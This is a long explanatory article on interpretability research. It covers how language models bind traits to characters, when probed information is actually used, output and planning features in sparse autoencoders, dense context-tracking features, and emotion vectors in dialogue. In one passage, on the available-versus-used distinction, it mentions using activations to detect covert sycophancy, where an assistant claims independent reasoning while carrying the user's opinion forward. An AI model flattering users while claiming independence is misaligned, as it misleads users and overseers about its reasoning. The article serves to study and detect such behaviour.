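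Bogdan and Lindsey also rewrote descriptions in the first person ("I wake at dawn without alarms"), so that the two speakers described themselves. This made no detectable difference to the slots. The researchers found no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct either. At least in these models, a trait that the user claims and a trait that the user gives to a fictional character seem to occupy the same directions.

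Traits from user turns persisted slightly longer into the conversation than traits from assistant turns. The researchers suggest that post-training may have taught the model to rely more on the preceding user message. The additional slots were less stable than the main two, which represent the current and prior entities. Qwen3-0.6B had only those two, and the additional slots were organised differently in Qwen and Llama. The clean structure also broke down when one turn described several characters.

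### Questions that use the prior-entity slot

This probing does not show that the model uses the previous character's trait. Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether it does with four questions, using much simpler lists and 200 trials per question.

**Who came after Alice?** A typical list introduced Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine in that order, each with a short sentence giving one trait, such as "Alice is tall." The researchers wrote the beginning of the assistant's reply so that the next token had to be a name. They also made a version of the list with Alice's and Carol's sentences swapped, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the swapped list into the original.

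Those two sentences have the same words at the same positions in both lists, so their activations differ only because attention has brought in different content from the preceding text. The patch shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David, so the model uses something at those positions that depends on who was mentioned earlier.

The researchers also patched *keys* and *values* separately. A position's key is the vector that attention heads use to score it, and its value is the content they copy from it. Patching keys had the larger effect. This is consistent with the question directing attention to the position marked "the previous character is Alice", from which the model can then retrieve Bob's name. Bogdan and Lindsey liken this mechanism to an *induction head*, an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated sequence, for instance by predicting "Smith" after "John" because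 "John Smith" appeared earlier.

**Do any adjacent characters have opposite traits?** Here the researchers wanted to make the model report a conflict that the list did not contain. Patching was unsuitable because activations copied at "cool" from a text in which Alice was uncool would have carried over the model's detection of the conflict along with Alice's trait.

They used steering instead, with averaged directions from 1,000 other lists. For each trait $x$, they averaged the activations at every trait word that followed a character with trait $x$:

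$$v^{\text{prior}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{p,i} \mid x_{p,i-1} = x\right]$$

where $h_{p,i}$ is the activation at the trait word of character $i$ in list $p$, and $x_{p,i-1}$ is the trait of the character before. At "cool" in Bob's sentence, they then added

$$\Delta^{\text{prior}} = \lambda\left(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\right)$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.1, at every layer. Stronger steering seemed to destroy the representation of Bob's own trait.

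Steering the input to the MLP blocks made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely to. Steering the keys and values had no such effect. MLP blocks work on one position at a time, so they probably compare the two characters' traits at Bob's position. The corresponding test on Alice's own trait was less informative because steering in either direction increased "yes" answers, which suggests that it damaged the computation. The steering directions were averages, not the probe's own weights, so the experiment supports the existence of a usable prior-entity representation but does not directly test the probe's slot.

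The model had to say whether any character in the list was tall. In one version Alice was tall, and in the other she was funny. Copying the activations for Alice's sentence from the "tall" version into the "funny" version made "yes" more likely, while copying those for Bob's sentence had almost no effect.

Bogdan and Lindsey exchanged Alice's and Carol's traits and had the model complete a sentence naming the tall character. Patching Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the name, but patching the sentences just after them, which described Bob and David, did not. They also mention, without giving details, that steering the prior-entity directions had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

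The patches in these last two tests replaced whole activation vectors, so they carried everything the model stored in Bob's sentence about a tall Alice, including anything the probe had missed. This makes the lack of effect more convincing than if the researchers had changed only the directions that the probe reads. For the question about who came after Alice, replacing whole vectors is a limitation, because any part of them could have caused the change.

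Ignoring this copy of Alice's trait may help the model answer correctly. If attention treated "the previous character is tall" as a match for "tall", it would select Bob's sentence, and the model might name Bob as the tall one. Separate directions help avoid that mistake. The study did not test this explanation, and it would not explain why the model also ignores the copy when asked whether anyone is tall, since a match at Bob's position would do no harm there.

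Bogdan and Lindsey left the original activations at Alice's sentence in place while they patched Bob's, so they did not test whether the model would use Bob's positions if it could no longer attend to Alice's. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a related test that blocked attention to an entity's own tokens but not to the tokens around them. The model mostly produced wrong names or no name at all, except when a short description followed the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". The description could store information about the name, but only if it was factually correct. Copies at other positions can therefore sometimes support recall, and whether they do may depend on what the model already knows about the entity.

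### Available and used

Bogdan and Lindsey distinguish information that is *available* in activations from information that the model *uses*. A probe can decode Alice's trait in Bob's sentence whatever the question, so the trait is available there. The model uses it to detect a conflict with Bob's trait, but not to answer whether anyone is tall. Calling a representation "used" or "unused" therefore requires specifying the question.

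This gap also occurs outside lists of characters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) states the distinction as a general principle, and recommends changing the information to see whether later computations change with it. The gap can also explain errors. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct value 73.9 per cent of the time when the model had given a wrong one, which was 37 times better than chance.

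A model can even represent the value it reports separately from the value it reasons with. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained a small set of directions so that replacing the activations along them would change the reported colour. The replacement always changed the reported colour but never the recipient. A different set, trained to change the recipient, always did so, and also changed the reported colour in 32 per cent of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

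Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) also provide some evidence from SAE features in *Decodability is Not Causality*, though on truthfulness rather than entities. They started with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, then ranked an SAE's features once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

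The researchers then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the difference was smaller, 10.5 per cent against 5.9. Even so, a feature can contribute strongly to a probe's output and have little effect on the model's answer.

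Failing to decode Alice's trait at some position also would not prove that the position is irrelevant to questions about her. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and found positions in the middle layers where probes recovered little about the count, yet patching those positions changed the model's answer.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that if a user's opinion appears at the assistant's token positions while the assistant claims to be reasoning independently, that might be a sign of covert sycophancy, provided the opinion also affects the response. Their results show why this condition is needed, since a model that has read the user's message may carry the opinion forward without using it.

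### Two people and one object

In the two tests about tallness, the model could find the answer at Alice's own sentence. The earlier example, "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", rules this out because both relations are complete only at the last word. In the full prompt, a second sentence, about drinks, reverses the two people's roles.

Bogdan and Lindsey made 100 variations, each with four continuations, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", that required the model to choose between the two objects. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers excluded answers that named neither object, but every model they report named one of the two on at least 79 per cent of prompts.

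Qwen3-32B, the model whose slots had been studied most closely, often chose the wrong object, as did Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also did poorly. Within each family, the more capable model always did better. Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models did much better in both control conditions, which used separate sentences or put the food first. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude from this that the difficulty lies in storing and retrieving two bindings at one position. This is reasonable, but putting the food first also replaces an unusual construction with a more ordinary passive one. A model might fail on the original because it parses "Alice prepares" as complete without an object and so never links Alice to the food, leaving no second relation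 to retrieve. The models' answers alone cannot distinguish a failure to parse the sentence from a failure to store or retrieve its content.

How Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most reliable models, succeed is also unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey offer three possibilities:

- The model could combine each person with a verb in a single direction, such as "Alice prepares", and store two such directions at "food".
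- It could place "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another, so that sharing a slot marks which belong together.
- It could avoid the problem by storing one relation at "food" and the other at the full stop after it.

Earlier work lends some support to the idea of combined directions. According to Bogdan and Lindsey, Feng and Steinhardt showed that the verb partly changes the binding tag the model places on the object, so the tag on "food" after "Alice prepares" differs from the one after "Alice consumes". A model that reasons in writing before it answers can instead rewrite the text as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." and work from the simpler sentences. The models in the experiment could not do this because they had to name the object immediately.

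### Reading "Bob" and "food"

Suppose an interpreter has a feature list for the word "Bob" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and finds "tall" on it. The bound reading would make Bob tall. At this position that is especially unsafe, because the causal mask keeps "cool" out of the vector and the text has so far given only Alice's trait. Any trait at "Bob" that comes from the text must be hers. (Traits that the model associates with the name, or expects to come next, could also be active there.)

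Bogdan and Lindsey's patching suggests that the model does not rely on the "tall" feature in Bob's sentence for every question about Alice, even though the feature describes her. Removing it would probably not stop Qwen3-32B from answering that someone in the list is tall, or from naming Alice, but it might change whether the model reports a conflict between Alice and Bob. An interpreter who tested only the questions about tallness would conclude that the feature does nothing.

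At "food", a list of active features containing "Alice", "Bob", "prepares" and "consumes" would fit either pairing of people and verbs. A reader could fill in the correct pairing from the sentence, but that would not show that the model knows it. Qwen3-32B answers questions about such pairings at close to chance, so it may not have stored the pairing, or may be unable to retrieve it. A wrong answer would not show that the pairing is missing from the activations, as the probe in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* illustrates. This example is hypothetical, since Bogdan and Lindsey did not probe activations at "food" or run an SAE there.

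Their probe results don't show how an SAE would decompose the same vectors. It might learn one feature for "the current character is calm" and another for "the previous character is calm". It might also merge the two, spread the previous character's trait over several seemingly unrelated features, or leave it in the reconstruction error. The low correlation between the slots' weights means the directions are different enough for separate features to be possible, but not that an SAE is likely to learn them. A weaker trace of an earlier character may contribute too little to the reconstruction to justify its own feature.

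One small SAE, with only 1,024 features, learned features that respond differently to the same name depending on its role. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained it only on activations from the final position of unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". For each of 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when the name belonged to the recipient than when it belonged to the giver, or the reverse. The recipient's name is also the correct next word at that position, so a feature that seems to mean "Mary is the recipient" might only raise the probability of "Mary".

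Bogdan and Lindsey found slots in three open-weight models, but examined only Qwen3-32B's use of them. For the newer models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they measured only answers. Those two models may have a prior-entity slot that also supports explicit recall, or they may distribute the relations across positions, which would make such a slot unnecessary. In the first case, a "tall" feature in Bob's sentence could affect answers about Alice in ways that it does not in Qwen3-32B.

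## Features that describe the passage or the text to come

Some features concern words that come later in the text, unlike the feature for Alice's height in a sentence about Bob, which concerns someone already mentioned. An output feature promotes particular upcoming tokens, and it can easily be mistaken for a description of the token where it is active.

### The current word and the next word

Suppose a text mentions a motherboard, which the tokenizer splits into "mother" and "board", and "mother" appears again later. A feature for "the current token is 'mother'" should be active both times, but a feature for "say 'board' next" only the second time, because the pair is then earlier in the text and the model can predict that it will recur. On the bound reading, both features would describe a mother.

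In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention layer outputs in models of up to 2 billion parameters and found features of the "say 'board'" kind. An early example, from a two-layer model, was strongly active when a token that had earlier been followed by "board" appeared again. Removing this feature mostly harmed predictions of "board", which accounted for 82 per cent of the total increase in loss. Its weaker activations often occurred in unrelated text.

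The feature depended almost entirely on one induction head. The researchers picked out 586 features that relied mainly on this head and checked whether each became active when a repeated pair predicted its token. Of these, 450 did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Only 3 of 500 comparison features did. Kissane and colleagues later used SAEs to ask why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. The features suggested that some heads respond to long repeated stretches of text and others to short ones, and further analysis confirmed this.

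Ameisen and colleagues found output features mainly in late layers, which the architecture may explain. The first layers have little to represent besides the token's own embedding. After the last attention block, information in a token's vector can no longer move to other positions, so the vector is used only to predict the next token. Many features near the end of the network are therefore likely to concern the next word, even at a person's name.

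### A rhyme planned at the line break

Features can also represent a word that is still several tokens away. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They analysed this with a *cross-layer transcoder* of 30 million features, each of which can contribute to several layers, so the evidence comes from transcoder features rather than from an SAE.

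When the researchers traced the choice of "rabbit" backwards, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. Features at "it", the end of the first line, had activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for the candidate words. At the last position before the rhyme, the "rabbit" features from the line break contributed to a separate group of "say rabbit" features.

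There is no rabbit in the first line, and the line break does not refer to anyone. An interpreter who applied the "rabbit" feature to the man with the carrot would be describing him with a word from a line that had not yet been written.

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activations of the original model. They subtracted the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", trying this at each position. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. The plan also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a transition that suited "habit" instead.

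They also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about clouds and rain, the "green" feature produced "And all the world is wet and green." One of the lines they present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the animal's meaning as well as the word itself.

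The "green" feature came from another poem, where the model had planned that word. It is also active on the word "green" in many other contexts, including misspellings. A labeller who looked at those passages would reasonably call it "the word 'green'". At a line break, however, it can represent a word the model plans to use later, so even a correct label may not specify whether the feature describes the current text or the text to come.

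Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked features for some of the planned words. They chose their case studies from their successes, and say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*What's the Plan?* (2026) tests for planning in models other than Claude 3.5 Haiku and distinguishes two kinds. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, it generates words in the second line that make the rhyme easier to reach. In many models, steering with a single vector at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Steering also changed answers in question answering, such as "whale". These results make it less likely that planning is unique to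 Claude 3.5 Haiku, but because they come from steering vectors, they do not show whether an SAE would have a feature for each planned word.

### Four projections of one feature

A labeller who works from passages learns when a feature is active, but has to infer what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compare each SAE feature with the model's own weights, which requires no text at all. They multiply the feature's encoder vector $w_k$ or its direction $d_k$ by one of the model's matrices, which gives four projections:

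$$\text{tokens recognised: } w_k W_E^{\top} \qquad \text{tokens predicted: } \text{norm}(d_k)\, W_U$$

$$\text{effect on queries: } \text{norm}(d_k)\, W_Q^{(h)} \qquad \text{effect on keys: } \text{norm}(d_k)\, W_K^{(h)}$$

$W_E$ contains every token's embedding and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Head $h$ in the next layer forms its queries with $W_Q^{(h)}$ and its keys with $W_K^{(h)}$, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before each of these steps. The projections onto tokens give one score for every token in the vocabulary. The query projection shows how the feature changes what its position attends to, and the key projection shows how the feature changes how much later positions attend to its position.

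As an invented example, let the embedding of "mother" be (1, 0) and that of "board" be (0, 1). A feature with $w$ = (1, 0) and $d$ = (0, 1) responds to "mother" and predicts "board". A second feature, with $w$ and $d$ both equal to (0, 1), only records that the current token is "board". If the model uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, this second feature also scores as predicting "board".

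This ambiguity affects Gemma-2, which uses one table for both purposes. Llama-3.1-8B has separate tables. Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens.

In Llama, the share of features classed as semantic by their predicted tokens starts near zero and rises to more than 50 per cent in the last layer. The share classed as semantic by their recognised tokens starts very high but is negligible after the first third of the network. The two projections therefore separate input features from output features quite well. In Gemma, both projections give the same U-shaped curve, so a high prediction score in an early layer may only mean that the feature records the current word.

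The percentages depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds. In Llama, the average share of features classified as semantic from their predicted tokens falls from 33 to 7 per cent as the thresholds move from lenient to strict, but the pattern across layers hardly changes.

They then removed individual semantic features while the model processed the text that activated each one most. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the score of that feature's top predicted token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and at most 0.13 for the comparison features. In Gemma-2-9B, the effect on the whole next-token distribution was about ten times as large at layer 40 as at layer 5, which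 fits the idea that features in later layers matter more for the next word.

These tests confirm that the features affect the tokens the projection predicts, but not that this is their main function. In the invented example, removing the feature that records "board" would also lower the score for "board" as the next word, even if the model was unlikely to repeat the word.

Liu and Deng simulated how each feature, acting as a query, would divide its attention among all the features in the dictionary. They call a feature a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, ten or fewer others would receive more than 95 per cent of its attention. They call it a *key hub* if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than a quarter of their attention. Removing a query specialist typically changed where its position attended 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature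 did. For key hubs, the factor was 9 to 37, but in absolute terms removing one typically changed the average attention from later positions by only about a thousandth.

In Gemma and the later layers of Llama, features without a coherent group of tokens tended to take part in attention more strongly than semantic features did. Such a feature could be active at "Bob" mainly to help later positions find Bob's sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey's key patching suggested something similar for the question of who came after Alice. An automatic labeller would still describe such a feature by whatever its top passages had in common.

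The projections have several blind spots:

- They cover the queries and keys of the next layer only. A feature that matters two layers later can go unnoticed.
- They leave out the values, and so what a head copies. The "rabbit" features at the line break influenced the final word from several positions away, and none of the four projections would reveal such a path.
- They treat each feature in isolation. If an SAE divides one concept between two features, each of them gets a lower score.
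- The removal test applies only to what a feature writes. Liu and Deng did not test causally which tokens switch a feature on, and relied on the weights and on a language model's judgement that the recognised tokens form coherent groups.

A feature can also affect the output mainly through other features. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, Lindsey and colleagues found a transcoder feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in astronomical tables, lists of costs and academic citations where the next token depended on such a sum. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

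Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of its influence went through features for the sum, so projecting it onto the unembedding would reveal little about its role. A labeller reading this citation might connect the feature with journals or with *Polymer*, but neither label would fit the tables.

### Features that follow the passage

Many SAE features are active far too often to describe one entity or one upcoming word. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features (or "latents"), which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Researchers had suspected that such features were by-products of training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features,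 but removing an equal number of other directions did not have this effect. The density therefore seems to come from the model's activations.

Their main analysis used existing SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. They sorted the dense features with an automatic test for each kind:

| What the feature tracks | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation above 0.4 in size | Early layers for sentences and paragraphs, all depths for the whole text |
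| Whether the word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts the feature's activity well | Early layers |
| The idea currently active in the passage | Steering usually moves the continuation the expected way | Middle layers |
| How uncertain the next-token prediction is | The feature reads directions that the unembedding almost ignores | Last layers |
| The first letter of the next word | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share that letter | Last layer |

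None of these is a trait of a person. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", a feature for position in the sentence would be just as active at "Bob" if Bob were short or French. A feature related to uncertainty concerns the model's own prediction. Sun and colleagues found that removing one such feature changed how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, and most of the effect disappeared when they held a rescaling step fixed. Other features that passed the same test had little effect on uncertainty, so the test only identifies candidates.

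The letter features show the same contrast as "mother" and "board", on a smaller scale. Earlier work had linked SAE features to the first letter of the *current* token, whereas these features promote or suppress sets of *next* tokens that share a first letter. In the last layer, 114 features passed the test, 21 of them dense. At "is" in "Bob is cool", a feature that promotes words beginning with C would not describe the spelling of Bob's name.

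Most dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two features for the two ends of one line. The tests leave more than half of the dense features unexplained. Because dense features are so often active together, the SAE may have learned mixtures of the model's real directions.

### Features whose subject changes from text to text

The features that follow the passage's current idea, which Sun and colleagues call *context-binding* latents, are the hardest to label. They tend to be active over long stretches of consecutive tokens. When the main topic or entity changes, one feature in a pair often stops being active and the other starts. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

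The researchers asked a language model to explain one of these features from five examples at a time. When all the examples came from one text, the explanations were about specific subjects, such as a fantasy book series or the rock band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different texts, the explanations were as vague as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". A feature like this can have a label that is accurate for one text and wrong for the next, or a label so general that it is almost uninformative for both.

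Vague explanations alone would prove little, since explanations of any feature can overfit a few similar examples. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether the features steer the model towards ideas from the particular text:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and recorded the phrases on which each feature of a pair had been active.
2. They had the model continue the passage three times, once normally and once steered towards each feature.
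3. A language model judged whether each continuation resembled the phrases for one feature, those for the other, or neither clearly.

If steering had no consistent effect, roughly half of the changes in judgement from one feature to the other should go in the intended direction. For one pair of features in layer 13, 81.5 per cent did. One feature of this pair had been active on text about children's mental health in one passage and about promotions at a restaurant chain in another.

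The researchers also repeated the judgements using phrases from other texts. For the most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of continuations unclear when the phrases came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. Steering towards the feature had brought back an idea from the passage at hand, and what the feature stood for in other passages did little to help the judge recognise that idea.

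Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair acts as a register for whichever idea is active. They acknowledge that it might instead represent a constant property too abstract to describe. Their experiment can't easily rule this out. If a direction always meant "the main subject rather than an aside", steering towards it would also bring up specific ideas, because the model would take the main subject from the passage.

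Either explanation is a problem for the bound reading. Suppose one feature of a pair is active throughout Alice's description and the other throughout Bob's. An interpreter might name them after Alice and Bob, but in the next text the first feature might be active throughout a recipe. Bogdan and Lindsey's current-entity slot, found with probes, also applies to different people in different texts, but its direction for "calm" still means calm. With a context-binding feature, an interpreter has to get even the content from the surrounding passage.

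### When the next word is also true of the entity

An interpreter could accept all this and still argue that output features often describe the current entity. If a text is about Bob, the next words probably are too. A feature that promotes "tall" after "Bob is" comes close to describing Bob as tall.

A feature that predicts the next word can also identify the thing under discussion. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The transcoder features that led to the answer included a group for Texas and a group for "say Austin". The sentence is about the capital of Texas, so "Austin" is both its next word and its subject. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The output feature therefore depended on which state the model represented, as one would expect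 if it reflects a fact about that state. An interpreter still has to attach the feature to the right entity, because the prompt never names Austin and the only city it names is Dallas.

A feature that promotes the next word may not describe the entity under discussion. In a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", the features active just before the answer include a group for "say large", although the word under discussion is still "small". Treating that group as a description would give a small thing the opposite size. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", which they had to add at six times their normal strength. This weakened the "say large" features and made the model produce a synonym instead, although the features for "small" earlier in the computation did not change. The "say large" features tracked the answer to the question,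 which can change while the entity stays the same. A prompt that ended in "Bob is not" would create the same problem for a feature that promotes "tall".

An output feature does not always match the word the model produces. Given `(4 + 5) * 3 ==`, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 27. The features for adding 4 and 5 still push it towards "9", while other features respond to the further step in the expression and use 9 as an intermediate result. Someone who found only the push towards "9" would be wrong about both the model's answer and the value of the expression.

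The reply is more convincing when the model is writing the text itself, because what it plans to write can then become true of a character. One of the poems in the rhyme experiment began "There once was a bot named Claude". When the researchers added the "green" feature at the line break, the model continued with "who tried to be helpful and green." The finished poem calls the bot green only because the feature was active before the model wrote that line. An interpreter who found "green" at the line break would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model already represented the bot as green.

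## Emotion directions in dialogue and whose emotion they represent

In a conversation, an active emotion direction could concern the user, the assistant, someone they are discussing, or the reply about to begin. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that help distinguish these cases. Its directions are averaged differences in activations for 171 emotion words, not SAE features.

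### From stories to emotion vectors

For every emotion, the researchers had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which made 205,200 stories in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so in one story a nervous character wipes his palms on his jeans for the third time in as many minutes. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all positions from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{h}_e$ is this average for the stories about emotion $e$, the *emotion vector* is

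$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

These differences still picked up some things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions along which those activations varied (enough to explain half the variance), and removed these directions from every vector. They measured how active an emotion was at a position by projecting the activation there onto the emotion's vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

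The vectors passed some basic checks. In a large collection of other documents, they were strongly active on text that illustrated the corresponding emotion. Projecting the "desperate" vector onto the unembedding gave high scores to words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

The stories' labels specified an emotion but not who felt it, whereas Bogdan and Lindsey's probes had a separate label for each character. Some stories were in the first person and others in the third, and the averages covered names, verbs and punctuation. A vector made this way may respond to fear in general, whoever is afraid, which is close to what Sofroniew and colleagues found. They describe the vectors as tracking the *operative* emotion, the one most relevant at a given position to understanding the text and predicting what comes next.

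### The user's last token and the colon before the reply

In the chat format, the word "Assistant" and a colon come between the user's message and the reply. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the mood that would suit the reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, and in another the user complains that the last response was a waste of time. Emotion activations at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those at the colon (r = 0.11), although only a few tokens separate the two positions. "Loving" was more active at the colon than at the end of the user's message in every case, even after the complaint.

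The model then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. Emotions at the colon predicted the reply's average emotions well (r = 0.87), and emotions at the end of the user's message predicted them less well (r = 0.59). These figures are rough because they come from eight prompts, and they may not all describe the same measurements. If two of the correlations among three sets of values are 0.11 and 0.87, the third cannot be higher than about 0.59, which is the value reported.

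The emotions represented at the colon could be the Assistant's own, or they could be the tone of the upcoming text, much as an output feature represents the next word. This experiment can't distinguish the two readings because the upcoming text is the Assistant's own speech. But it gives a reason to treat the user's mood and the Assistant's as separate signals, even at positions this close together.

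### The same words with different emotions

In another prompt, a cheerful user has just taken some Tylenol, says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The dose is either a safe 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000, so the two versions differ by only one digit. At that digit, the early layers showed no systematic difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active on the user's words when the dose was dangerous, and the difference was greatest at the colon.

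On the bound reading, the user would be terrified, which is the opposite of what the message expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity on the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation. Some of it might also prepare for a worried reply, since later positions can draw on information stored there. Either way, the emotion is not the user's. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found that emotion vectors in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also respond to changes in quantities like these.

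Conversely, the mood of one sentence can carry over into the next. In a third prompt, a user married for ten years writes that things have lately been either really hard or really good. The rest of the message, identical in both versions, describes a big anniversary party with close friends and live music. In the early layers, the "happy" vector's activation differed between the versions mainly at "hard" or "good". In the late layers, the difference persisted through the party description. It peaked at "throwing", was small after that, and became large again at the colon.

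The two descriptions of the party have the same tokens, so the difference must come from attention to the earlier sentence. Someone who read "happy" as a fact about the party would describe the same party in two different ways. The vector seems to represent the couple's situation, or the reply the model is preparing, in which it would congratulate one couple and be more cautious with the other.

Which layer the interpreter reads also matters. The researchers compared messages in which users said they were feeling an emotion with messages in which they said they were *not*. In the early layers, the matching vector was about equally active at the emotion word in both versions. By the late layers, it had dropped to near zero in the negated version but remained strong in the other. An interpreter reading an early layer would therefore attribute to the user an emotion the user had just denied.

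### When the text returns to a person

The bound reading has more support in texts about two people with different emotions. The researchers wrote 16 texts of the form "Person A is [one emotion] but Person B is [another]", each followed by a statement that mentioned both people again. Each emotion word activated the matching vector from the early layers on. At a later mention of a person, such as "her" for a friend who was calm, activation of the vector for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

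"Her" has no emotional content of its own, so the model must have linked the word to a person and retrieved that person's emotion from earlier in the text. An interpreter who read the active emotion as a description of that person would be right in later layers, but in early layers would conclude that the person had no particular emotion.

This success depends on the text having already stated the emotion, so a second mention is a better place to look than the first. The interpreter must also know who "her" refers to, because the vector contains only the emotion.

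The other person's emotion may still be represented at a position where its measured value is low. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 stores a second person's emotion along different directions, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for traits in other models, a vector for the current person's emotion would miss it. The test with 16 texts did not change the activations, so it also doesn't show whether the model uses the retrieved emotion to continue the text.

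### Present speaker and other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model represents the user's and the Assistant's emotions differently. They generated dialogues between a person and an AI and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. For each emotion, they computed four averaged directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

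| | On the user's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The user's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker directions were highly similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions. Directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal between the two groups. For example, the direction for an angry user during the user's turn is very similar to the one for an angry Assistant during the Assistant's turn, but nearly orthogonal to the one for an angry user during the Assistant's turn. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker group.

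Neither group of directions was specific to the user or the Assistant. The researchers got much the same directions when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, and when they presented the dialogue as a story that the Assistant was telling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls such representations "relationally indexed". They resemble the current-entity and prior-entity slots, but the similarities among emotions followed nearly the same pattern in both groups, whereas Bogdan and Lindsey found that the similarities among traits changed considerably between slots. The two studies used different models and methods, so this difference may not mean much.

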